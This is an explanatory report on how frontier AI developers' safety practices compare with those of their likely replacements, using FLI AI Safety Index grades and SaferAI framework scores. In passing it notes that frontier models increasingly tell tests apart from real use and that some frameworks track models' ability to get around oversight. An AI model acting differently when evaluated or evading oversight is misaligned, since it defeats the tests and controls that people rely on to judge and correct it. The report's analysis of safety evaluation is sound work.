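# Comparing frontier AI developers' safety practices with those of their likely replacements

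## What is a replacement-level baseline, and why compare AI developers with one?

A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train AI models at or near the highest capability available. These frontier developers compete for the same customers, researchers and computer chips. Their work carries some catastrophic risk, meaning a chance of very large or irreversible harm, such as a mass-casualty attack that a model helped to plan or the loss of human control over AI. A developer's share of responsibility for that risk depends partly on who would do its work if it did not. Its replacement-level baseline is the safety practice to expect from whoever would take its place if it vanished.

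Companies already reason this way about themselves. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is its published framework for finding, measuring and limiting catastrophic risks from its models. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. The current version drops that commitment. Anthropic argues that what matters to society is the combined risk from all developers, and that if one company paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the London research institute GovAI, describes this as a collective action problem. Google DeepMind's framework contains a related claim, that some safeguards lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them.

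This argument is convenient for the companies that make it because it can excuse weaker safeguards, but it may also be true. Comparing a developer with its likely replacements is one way to check.

### Where the idea comes from

The term "replacement level" comes from baseball statistics. When a team loses a starting player, it promotes someone from the minor leagues or picks up a player another club has let go, at almost no cost. Sports Illustrated's *What's His VORP?* (2004) explains how the analyst Keith Woolner used this fact to create Value Over Replacement Player, a statistic that counts the runs a player produces beyond what this "freely available talent" would. The magazine's example is Barry Bonds, the San Francisco Giants' left fielder. In 2003, Bonds would have raised an otherwise average line-up's scoring from 4.64 to 5.47 runs a game. When Woolner compared him with a cheap substitute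 instead of an average player, and adjusted for playing time and position, he found that Bonds had been worth 114.6 runs to the Giants that season.

A player's value on this measure depends on who else could do his job. Baseball Prospectus' *Prospectus Toolbox* compares Joe Mauer and Nick Johnson, whose batting records in the same season were very similar. Mauer scored 66.9 and Johnson 51.0, largely because Mauer was a catcher and Johnson a first baseman, and catchers as a group hit much worse. In the same way, a given standard of safety practice is worth more at an AI developer whose likely replacements are careless. Values can also be negative. The pitcher Steve Blass scored −48.3 in 1973, so his team would have done better with a replacement-level pitcher. Analysts still argue about how good a replacement player is, because he is hypothetical and has no record to look up.

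Unlike baseball, which has a pool of spare players, the AI industry has no spare frontier developers. If a developer disappeared, most of its work would go to companies already at or near the frontier, each taking some share. These rivals and their shares make up the developer's replacement mix. The baseline is a blend of their practices, so it need not match those of the worst company in the field.

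80,000 Hours, which advises people on socially useful careers, has applied similar reasoning to jobs. *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) describes a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. Had she turned the job down, someone else would probably have taken it and saved many of the same patients, so her true effect is smaller than 100 lives. In the article, 80,000 Hours apologises for having taught a misleadingly simple version of this argument, including as a partial defence of harmful jobs. Replaceability shows that a person's true effect is smaller than their direct effect, but not how much smaller, and a very harmful job can still do a lot of harm after the reduction. The size of the reduction depends on whether the employer could find someone else suitable, how good the next-best candidate is, and what that person does instead.

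All of these complications apply to companies. If a developer closed, some of its work might stop, and its engineers would take their skills to other firms.

### Absolute risk, marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Absolute risk is the total risk, measured without a baseline. Marginal risk is the risk that a model or developer adds to a stated baseline. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) note in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that marginal risk is generally easier to measure, because catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence for estimating their absolute probability. Estimating marginal risk requires a counterfactual, a description of how things would have gone without the model or developer.

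*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes one way to estimate the risk that AI adds. The analyst breaks a harmful scenario, such as a cyberattack, into steps and estimates how each step would go without language models, using historical rates, incident reports and expert review. The analyst then repeats the estimate with the models included, and the difference is the marginal risk. The risk of losing control of AI would not exist without AI, so all of it counts as marginal.

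*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating an increase in risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Similarly, a catastrophe that becomes "twice as likely" could have gone from one in a million to two in a million, or from 5% to 10%.

Analysts and companies use several different baselines:

- No AI, or almost none. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, quotes two examples. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons asks how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's compares with a world without generative AI.
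- The models of an earlier date, such as last year's. One of the weapons thresholds in Anthropic's policy gives, as an example, a world with only the best models of 2023.
- The developer's own previous model. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, took this approach in 2024 when it tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.
- A rival's model. Meta's framework treats a risk as critical only if the harmful scenario would not happen "without this particular model". *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies the same thinking to models that anyone can download: one that merely repeats what is cheap and accessible elsewhere adds little risk.
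- A likely successor. The comparison here is between a whole developer and the companies that would take its place.

The choice of baseline can determine the result of the comparison. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about whether the baseline includes existing AI models. If it does, each new model can look like a small step while the total risk climbs to a dangerous level. For example, if ten models in a row each add half a percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe, no single comparison looks alarming, but the total has risen by about five points. A baseline fixed at 2021 or 2023 would show the rise, so it is the better guide to how dangerous AI has become. It does not help in judging what would happen if one company left the field, because the other companies and their models would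 still be there.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies take into account the risk they expect from competitors' future systems, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. A company can also misjudge what its rivals are doing, since much of their safety work is not public. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks in October 2025 explicitly or implicitly referred to marginal risk relative to competitors.

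### The basic identity

A developer's effect on catastrophic risk, compared with its replacements, is a subtraction:

risk gap = risk in the world with the developer − risk in the world with its replacements

In symbols, G = R(D) − R(M), where D is the developer and M is its replacement mix. Both terms measure total risk in the world over the same period, such as ten years, including the risk from every other company and from how companies affect one another. G is negative if the world is safer with the developer in it, zero if the replacements would have left the world equally dangerous, and positive if they would have made it safer.

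Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, each do half of all frontier AI work. Alder is more careful, and its half carries a 2% chance of a catastrophe over ten years, compared with 3% for Birch's half. These risks are small enough that their overlap is tiny, so it is fair to add them.

| World | Risk from Alder's half of the work | Risk from Birch's half | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both companies operate | 2% | 3% | 5% |
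| Alder vanishes, Birch takes over its half | 3% | 3% | 6% |
| Alder vanishes, nobody takes over its half | 0% | 3% | 3% |
| Birch vanishes, Alder takes over its half | 2% | 2% | 4% |

Alder's risk gap is 5 − 6, or minus one percentage point, and Birch's is 5 − 4, or plus one. But Alder adds two percentage points of risk compared with leaving its place empty. Both statements about Alder are correct, and people who argue about whether a real company makes the world safer are often comparing it with different alternatives.

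The result depends heavily on how much of Alder's work Birch would pick up. If that share is f, the total risk without Alder is 3 + 3f percent, which equals 5% when f is two thirds. So although Alder is the safer company, it lowers the risk only if Birch would take over more than two thirds of its work. The example also assumes that Birch is equally careful with or without a competitor. The comparison would be less favorable to Alder if its presence made Birch hurry, and more favorable if Birch copied its safeguards.

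Even where Alder comes out ahead, a 5% chance of catastrophe is enormous, and Alder's own work accounts for two percentage points of it. A developer can be better than its replacement even when the risk is terrible with either one. The essay *Marginal Risk is BS* makes this objection with an analogy. A laboratory works on dangerous viruses with such poor security that it has a 1% chance every month of starting a pandemic. It then learns that another laboratory is just as careless. Nobody would say this makes the first laboratory's conduct acceptable.

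A reader's comment on the essay illustrates how small a marginal risk can look beside the total. Suppose each developer has an 80% chance of building an AI capable of killing everyone, and the first to succeed has only a 10% chance of having made it safe. With two developers, the chance of disaster is 96% × 90%, or 86.4%. A third developer raises it to 89.28%, adding only 2.88 points because disaster was already very likely. The essay's author accepts that such risks overlap, and that dividing the total by the number of developers overstates what each one adds. The objection to using marginal reasoning as an excuse still holds after that correction.

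### What the subtraction needs

Calculating the risk gap for a real company requires knowing how the developers' practices compare, who the replacements would be, and how a difference in practice changes the risk. Who the replacements would be depends partly on market outcomes, such as which companies would win the customers and hire the staff. The effect of practice on risk is the hardest to estimate, because a safety grade does not measure the probability of disaster. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cautions that numerical risk scores can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision. The same caution applies to any risk gap calculated for a real company.

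Practices are easier to compare, because developers publish some of them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes safety frameworks as typically covering a narrow set of severe and irreversible risks, with thresholds at which a company may pause until it has adequate safeguards. Companies began publishing these frameworks in September 2023, and by December 2025 METR counted twelve. All twelve described safeguards for releasing models, but only eight set conditions for halting development. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish such a framework and comply with it. Thresholds also differ between frameworks. Ziosi and colleagues explain that some are tripwires that lead to a decision not to release a model, while others trigger a specific set of stronger protections.

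To find out whether a model has reached a threshold, developers run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test what the model could do or help someone do. METR reports that for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic studied how much the model helped novices with tasks relevant to biological weapons, how well it could automate acquiring a pathogen, and how accurately it answered questions on a public biology benchmark. The quality of a company's safety practice depends on whether it tests early and thoroughly and acts on what it finds, not on how high its models score. Testing is getting harder because frontier models increasingly distinguish a test from real use, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*.

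Outside ratings turn this evidence into scores. Some cover only the documents. For example, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) lowered Google DeepMind's score for defining its risk tolerance after a new version of the company's framework let it justify releases by comparing its models' risk with that of competitors' models. Other ratings cover a company's wider conduct. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of seven experts graded nine companies, and the highest grade was a C+. Because the panel graded each company against an absolute standard, its grades can serve as the practice scores in a comparison with replacements, but someone else has to work out the baseline and subtract it.

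## How does the Future of Life Institute grade developers, and what has it found?

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that has worked since 2014 on reducing large-scale risks from technologies such as AI and nuclear weapons. Twice a year it publishes the AI Safety Index, in which outside experts grade the safety practices of leading AI companies. The latest edition, Summer 2026, came out in July 2026. Some of the institute's choices about which companies and practices to count, and how heavily to weigh them, affect the size of the gaps between companies' scores.

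### How the index works

The Future of Life Institute starts from 37 indicators, each covering something a company does or publishes. It sorts them into six domains:

- Risk Assessment (6 indicators): whether the company tests its models for dangerous capabilities, how hard it tries to draw those capabilities out, and whether outsiders check the results. One indicator covers human uplift trials, which are experiments that measure how much a model helps people to cause harm.
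- Safety Frameworks (4): how well the company's published framework identifies, measures and limits risks, and who is responsible for it. The institute borrows these indicators from SaferAI, another nonprofit that rates companies.
- Existential Safety (4): whether the company has a credible plan for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, monitors the models it uses internally, and publishes or supports relevant research.
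- Current Harms (9): results on safety benchmarks, privacy, watermarking of AI-generated content, serious incidents and military use.
- Governance & Accountability (4): the company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers.
- Information Sharing (10): whether the company publishes the instructions it gives its models, signs voluntary commitments, reports incidents and supports safety regulation.

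The institute mainly chooses companies that have released the most capable models, or that once did and still invest in new ones. It judged capability partly by the 11 April 2026 rankings on Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. It also includes at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten, but the institute kept it for one more edition because it was still investing in advanced research. Mistral, a French company, joined the index this year. The index can therefore include companies that are unlikely to replace an American developer, and it would omit any likely replacement outside its nine companies.

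The institute's staff collected evidence until 3 June 2026. Most of it was public, such as research papers, the technical reports that companies release with their models, testimony to governments, benchmark results and news stories. They also sent each company a 35-question survey about matters that companies rarely disclose, including whistleblowing policies, outside testing and internal use of models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it, but xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not.

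Seven experts then graded the evidence. Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Sharon Li, Tegan Maharaj and Yi Zeng are AI researchers at universities. Robert Trager studies international AI governance at Oxford, and Sneha Revanur runs Encode, a youth organization that campaigns for AI regulation. Each reviewer graded only the domains that matched their expertise, giving each company one letter grade per domain rather than one per indicator.

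Because the standards were absolute, every company could pass or every company could fail. The institute set no weights within a domain, so one reviewer might treat the lack of human uplift trials as decisive for Risk Assessment, while another might care more about outside testing.

The institute converts the letter grades to numbers on the US university scale, where an A is 4.0, a B is 3.0, a C is 2.0, a D is 1.0 and an F is 0. A plus adds 0.3 and a minus subtracts 0.3. The institute averages the reviewers' grades to get a company's score in each domain. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores, weighted equally. If three reviewers gave a company a B, a C+ and a C for Risk Assessment, its domain score would be (3.0 + 2.3 + 2.0) ÷ 3, or 2.43.

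### The scores in July 2026

Risk Assessment, Safety Frameworks and Existential Safety are the domains most directly related to catastrophic risk. The table shows each company's grades in those domains beside its overall score.

| Company | Overall score | Risk Assessment | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | D+ |
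| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The domain results are given only as letter grades, which lose information because the institute rounds down. The first edition, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), printed some domain scores as numbers too. Anthropic's 2.67 for Risk Assessment earned a C+ because a B- begins at 2.7. Rounding down also explains a small inconsistency in the 2026 report, which gives OpenAI a C in its tables and a C+ in its text. OpenAI's 2.28 is just short of the 2.3 required for a C+.

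In Risk Assessment, the panel put Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind well ahead of the rest. All three run documented tests, including some on versions of their models that don't refuse harmful requests, and work with outside testers. Reviewers found "gaping holes" in xAI's testing, such as a lack of data on whether its model could speed up AI research. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral gave reviewers almost nothing to assess.

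Even the leaders have large gaps. According to the Future of Life Institute, none of the nine companies ran a human uplift trial on the flagship model that the panel considered, and almost none had its evaluations independently reviewed. Only OpenAI disclosed how its outside testing relates to internal use, and it finished that testing after a period of broad use by its own staff. One reviewer accused companies of "safety-washing", or marketing their products as safer than the alternatives when the differences are marginal for the largest risks. If that is right, choosing one leading developer over another matters less than their letter grades suggest.

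The Safety Frameworks grades partly reflect whether a company has a framework. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published one. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have not, and got a D-, with credit mainly for signing voluntary commitments and having dedicated safety teams. Reviewers rated Anthropic's framework the most detailed. They complained that thresholds are rarely numerical and that it is often unclear who has the power to stop a release. For example, OpenAI's leadership can overrule its internal Safety Advisory Group, and xAI's framework doesn't name anyone with authority to decide.

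No developer did well on Existential Safety. Reviewers found that even Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had "no explicit safety strategy" for AI that could escape human control. The three scored above the others because they publish more research and support outside researchers. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". Another doubted that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is a good main line of defense, because detecting a problem does not prevent it.

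### How the scores have changed

The institute has published four editions. Z.ai appeared in the first two under its earlier name, Zhipu AI.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
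| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | not graded | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | not graded | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | not graded | not graded | not graded | 0.33 |

Anthropic has come first in every edition. Its lead over OpenAI was 0.81 points in December 2024, 0.54 in July 2025, 0.36 in December 2025 and 0.38 in July 2026. OpenAI did most of its catching up between the first two editions. It had declined to take part in the first survey, which lowered its grade by one step in one domain, or roughly 0.05 points overall. By July 2025 it had answered the survey in detail, and the Future of Life Institute noted that it was the only company to have published its full whistleblowing policy. Reviewers also preferred the approach to managing risk in OpenAI's framework over Google DeepMind's.

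The move from 0.36 to 0.38 is too small to mean anything. The institute has changed the number of indicators in every edition, from 42 to 33, then 35, then 37, and the two newest indicators cover serious incidents and military use. Russell, Krueger, Maharaj and Revanur have served on all four panels, but two other reviewers left and Trager joined between December 2025 and July 2026. Seven of the eight companies graded in both of those editions scored lower in July 2026, which may partly reflect worse conduct and partly a stricter panel.

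A developer's overall score can also stay flat while its grades in individual areas change. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic and OpenAI a B each for Risk Assessment, and both have since dropped to a C+. Anthropic was the only company credited with human trials of biological risk in July 2025, but it had none in its next round of testing. Its Safety Frameworks grade rose from C+ to B-, even though one reviewer blamed the company for undermining safety frameworks across the industry by weakening its promise to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that several companies have retreated from safety pledges.

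Meta was the only company to improve, and it moved from sixth place to fourth. Its grades rose in four domains:

- Safety Frameworks, from D+ to C-. Meta's updated framework says more about how it identifies risks and models threats.
- Risk Assessment, from D to D+. Meta did more internal and external testing, and its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find flaws, now cover catastrophic risks.
- Governance & Accountability, from D to D+. Meta described its whistleblowing policy in the survey, which it had not answered in December 2025. Reviewers still criticized it for enforcing an agreement that barred a former employee from disparaging the company.
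- Information Sharing, from D- to D+. Reviewers noticed a change of attitude toward the risks of advanced AI after Meta reshuffled its leadership.

Meta's Current Harms grade fell from D+ to D-, partly because of its record on children's safety. So Meta's rise is due more to better documents and additional testing than to how its products behave.

xAI went the other way, from fourth place to seventh. It skipped the survey for the first time, and its Information Sharing grade fell from C to D. Its Governance & Accountability grade fell from D to F, Risk Assessment from D to D-, and Safety Frameworks from D+ to D. The panel found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and no procedure at xAI that connects a breached threshold to a decision about release. Its Current Harms grade was already an F, and reviewers cited reports that people had used its chatbot Grok to make sexual images of children.

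xAI's fall in governance may not be entirely its own doing, however. Z.ai and DeepSeek also went from D to F in that domain, and Alibaba Cloud from D+ to D-. Reviewers disagreed about how to grade companies that publish little. Some saw nothing to evaluate, while others gave credit because nobody had reported any retaliation against whistleblowers there. DeepSeek's overall score went from 0.37 to 1.02 and back to 0.47 within a year, which is a bigger swing than the whole distance between Anthropic and OpenAI today. For companies that disclose little, a change of half a point from one edition to the next is weak evidence of a change in practice.

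### What equal weights do to the ranking

Each domain counts for a sixth of the overall score, regardless of how many indicators it has or how relevant it is to catastrophic risk. The domain that includes a company's plan for controlling superhuman AI has four indicators, and it counts as much as Information Sharing, which has ten, including whether the company answered the institute's own survey. Equal weights are reasonable for an index of responsible conduct in general, but a comparison of catastrophic risk needs different ones.

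A simple alternative is to average only Risk Assessment, Safety Frameworks and Existential Safety. The institute's reports give letter grades, not numbers, for these domains, but the letters and the overall scores together narrow down the result.

Meta's six letter grades, for example, are worth at least 6.3 points in total, but its published overall score of 1.32 implies a total of 7.92, which means rounding down to letters removed about 1.6 points. At most 1.1 of those points can have come from Current Harms, Governance & Accountability and Information Sharing, so at least 0.5 came from the three catastrophic-risk domains. The letters in those domains are worth at least 3.0 points, so their true total is at least 3.5. It must also be below 4.4, because a higher total would have meant a better letter in at least one of them. Meta's average across the three domains is therefore between 1.2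 and 1.5.

The same steps give a range for every company. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* also reports OpenAI's Risk Assessment score of 2.54, the highest of the nine.

| Company | All six domains | Risk Assessment, Safety Frameworks and Existential Safety only |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.1 to 2.3 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.0 to 2.3 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.8 to 1.9 |
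| Meta | 1.32 | 1.2 to 1.5 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.3 to 0.6 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.6 to 1.0 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.0 to 0.5 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.0 to 0.4 |

Anthropic's lead over OpenAI shrinks from 0.38 points to between 0 and 0.3. Most of its overall lead comes from Governance & Accountability, where it has a B and OpenAI has a C, and from Current Harms and Information Sharing. The pattern was even clearer in December 2025, when the two companies had the same letter grades in all three catastrophic-risk domains and Anthropic still led by 0.36 points overall.

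Google DeepMind stays third and Meta stays fourth. xAI probably rises from seventh to fifth, because it has a safety framework and does some testing, while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud get much of their overall scores from better grades for Current Harms.

So the gap in practices between Anthropic and OpenAI depends heavily on which practices are counted, while the gap between the top three and everyone else remains on both measures. Google DeepMind's lead over Meta is at least 0.3 points on the narrower measure. The comparison for any of the top three therefore depends greatly on whether its replacement mix consists mostly of the other two or also includes lower-ranked companies.

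The narrower average is still a judgment call, because governance could affect catastrophic risk too. For example, a whistleblower may be the first to reveal that a company has ignored its own framework. Giving governance extra weight would restore much of Anthropic's lead.

### What the index misses

The Future of Life Institute admits that it relies mainly on what companies choose to publish, so it often cannot tell whether a company has poor safety practices or just says little about them. It also cannot verify companies' claims, so it has to assume that their official reports are truthful. A secretive company's low score may therefore be too low or too high, and a company that publishes a lot may score well on claims that no outsider has checked.

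The grades leave out some important practices because companies keep them private. The clearest example is the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, so weak security could undo a lot of careful testing. Companies rarely disclose what they spend on protecting weights, and the institute looks instead at how they assess their models' cybersecurity risks. It also says it may undervalue safety culture, which is hard to document, and that reviewers' backgrounds inevitably shape their grades.

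Mistral and the institute itself have questioned whether one standard fits every developer. Mistral told the news agency AFP that the framework doesn't suit its way of developing models, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute cautioned that it was scoring Chinese companies on self-governance and information sharing, which are less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, and that China already regulated advanced AI. Reviewers now receive a summary of Chinese rules with the evidence, and they decide how far a legal duty should count as a company's own safety practice.

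The institute also campaigns for regulation. Its president, the MIT professor Max Tegmark, said alongside the July 2025 results that self-regulation "simply isn't working" and that legally binding standards were the only solution. Fortune (2025) reported that he blamed the poor grades in the following edition on a lack of regulation. The institute lists the index on its home page beside campaigns such as the Pro-Human AI Declaration, and in its summary of the 2026 results it says it wants to put reputational pressure on companies. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, was an early supporter of the institute (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025), but xAI's failing grade gives no sign of favoritism.

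The institute's politics affect the scores most directly through the Information Sharing domain. One indicator records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. Another covers a company's stance on safety laws, and reviewers faulted OpenAI for opposing California's Senate Bill 53. But removing the whole domain would make little difference at the top, where Anthropic's lead over OpenAI would be between 0.26 and 0.40 points, compared with 0.38 now. Any influence from the choice of reviewers is harder to measure, because the institute keeps their individual grades confidential.

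## How do SaferAI and other raters score developers, and what have they found?

SaferAI, the French nonprofit whose indicators the Future of Life Institute borrowed, specializes in risk management. Its own ratings are narrower than the institute's index but far more detailed. Its researchers read a company's published safety framework and score how firmly and specifically the company commits to managing catastrophic risks. These scores measure what companies promise, while other raters have tried to measure what companies disclose or actually do.

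### How SaferAI scores a framework

SaferAI published its first ratings in October 2024, and Chow (2024) reported in TIME that xAI scored worst. SaferAI graded companies out of five, based on everything they had published. Its post *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* reported that no company had come close to "strong" risk management, which required a score above four. By July 2025, when Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) covered a new edition, SaferAI was rating only companies' frameworks, using 65 criteria and a percentage scale.

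*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, by SaferAI's Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), explains the change to scoring only frameworks. A framework is a standing commitment, while a research paper may describe something a company did once. For example, Anthropic wrote in 2022 about open-ended red teaming, in which testers look for dangers that nobody has listed in advance. If Anthropic's framework doesn't mention the practice, an outsider can't tell whether it continues. The change also stops large companies from gaining an advantage just by publishing more.

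The 65 criteria adapt practices from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. A company following them would first set a risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept, such as a 1% chance per year of $500 million in damage. It would then choose measurable warning signs, such as a model's score on a hacking test, and pair each with a measure of how well its safeguards work, such as the share of bypass attempts that succeed. If a model crossed a warning threshold and the safeguards fell short of their own threshold, the company would stop until they met it.

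SaferAI groups the criteria into four dimensions:

| Dimension | What a framework should contain | Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | A list of the main known risks, a process for finding unknown ones, and models of how each could lead to harm | 9 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | A risk tolerance, warning thresholds, matching safeguard thresholds, and a policy on when to pause | 15 |
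| Risk treatment | Security for model weights, safeguards against misuse, measures against loss of control, and continued monitoring | 21 |
| Risk governance | Named decision-makers, people who can challenge them, audits, board oversight, whistleblowing and transparency | 20 |

Each dimension counts for a quarter of the total score, however many criteria it has, and SaferAI weights the criteria within each dimension by how important it judges them to be. Covering the main risks in the research literature is worth 5% of the total. The three criteria on measures against loss of control are worth 3.75% combined, so a company whose framework has no plan for controlling a misaligned model could lose less than four points.

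Graders give each criterion one of seven scores. A company gets 0% if its framework doesn't mention the subject, 10% for a bare acknowledgment, 25% for limited information and 50% for decent information with important gaps. Substantial detail earns 75%, excellent treatment 90% and exemplary treatment 100%. Firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than loose wording such as "we may consider". One researcher first scored three of the dimensions, another scored governance, and two more reviewed the scores for consistency. SaferAI publishes the quotations and reasoning behind each of the 780 scores.

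### One criterion for two companies

To score well on the 5% criterion mentioned above, for example, a framework has to cover cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; manipulation; automated AI research; and loss of control. SaferAI gives further credit for breaking loss of control into more specific risks and for explaining how the company chose its list.

Amazon's framework scored 25%. It covers weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research but leaves out manipulation and loss of control. Google DeepMind's framework, which scored 75%, covers the same risks as Amazon's and adds harmful manipulation. It also sets two levels of "instrumental reasoning", roughly a model's ability to understand its own situation and get around oversight.

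SaferAI then combines this score with the others in the dimension:

| Risk identification | Weight within the dimension | Amazon | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers the main known risks | 20% | 25% | 75% |
| Justifies leaving risks out | 20% | 0% | 10% |
| Looks for unknown risks | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| Models how risks lead to harm | 40% | 11% | 13% |
| Score for the dimension | | 11% | 22% |

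Google DeepMind's sum is 15 + 2 + 0 + 5.2, or 22.2%, and Amazon's is 5 + 0 + 2 + 4.4, or 11.4%.

Google DeepMind's 50-point advantage on the first criterion adds 2.5 points to its overall lead over Amazon. That lead is only about two points, so Amazon would tie or score slightly higher if both companies had listed the same risks. Amazon scores better elsewhere, especially on governance and on security, which it describes in three pages of detail.

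### What the twelve frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues scored every company that had published a framework as it promised at a 2024 international summit in Seoul. Besides the familiar developers, these included the Abu Dhabi AI company G42, the South Korean internet company Naver, and the smaller developers Magic and Cohere.

| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis and evaluation |
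|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 11% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 24% | 28% | 7% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 22% | 23% | 11% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% |
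| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 17% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% |
| Peer ceiling | 51% | 75% | 54% | 47% | 28% |

No company reached 50% in any dimension. The scores are low partly because SaferAI compares a young industry with others that have had decades to develop their methods. Stelling and colleagues call the criteria an "aspirational benchmark".

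Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI is too small to matter. The appendix totals differ from those in the main table by about that much, with Anthropic at 35%. The lead also depends entirely on governance, without which OpenAI would average 33% and Anthropic 29%. Anthropic scored well on governance for making an executive responsible for the policy, giving its safety reports to a trust outside the board, and promising not to use contracts to silence former employees who have safety concerns.

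G42's third place deserves some caution because SaferAI helped write G42's framework, as the researchers disclose. The score is also of little use for judging who could replace a leading developer, since SaferAI counts only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta as leaders in model capabilities.

Meta scored one point higher than Google DeepMind, although the Future of Life Institute's panel, which looks beyond the frameworks, ranks Google DeepMind higher. Meta's lead comes partly from a criterion on whether the company describes the outcomes it considers unacceptable. Meta scored 75% because it lists them for each type of risk, such as widespread economic damage from scams run at scale, while Google DeepMind scored 10% because it refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it. But the researchers criticize Meta for not mentioning loss of control, and Google DeepMind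 is the only company with tiered thresholds for misaligned models. Someone mainly worried about losing control of AI would have good reason to rank Google DeepMind higher.

Some weaknesses are common to the whole industry:

- Risk tolerance. Every company scored below 25%. OpenAI defines severe harm by its scale, as thousands of people killed or gravely hurt or economic losses in the hundreds of billions, but does not specify what probability of such harm it would accept.
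- Unknown risks. Eight of the twelve scored 0% for looking for dangers outside their existing categories. OpenAI's first framework had a workstream for this, which it later dropped.
- Loss of control. The median score for countermeasures was 6%. Companies mostly describe research they intend to do.
- Outside testing. No company promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

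The table leaves out companies that have no framework. Six that signed the Seoul commitments, including Mistral and Z.ai, had not published one at the time of the assessment, and Alibaba and DeepSeek had not signed the commitments. A company that promises nothing would get 0% on SaferAI's scale, and adding these eight as zeros would lower the median from 18% to about 10%. The 18% median would therefore be too high an estimate for a replacement mix that includes many companies without frameworks.

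### What the peer ceiling means

The peer ceiling is the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice found at any of the twelve companies on each of the 65 criteria. SaferAI calculates it by taking the highest score on each criterion and combining these with the usual weights. Such a company would have G42's management risk committee, Amazon's detailed security measures, NVIDIA's safety drills and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. Like Anthropic, it would test its models at fixed intervals and whenever it had used a given amount of extra computing power.

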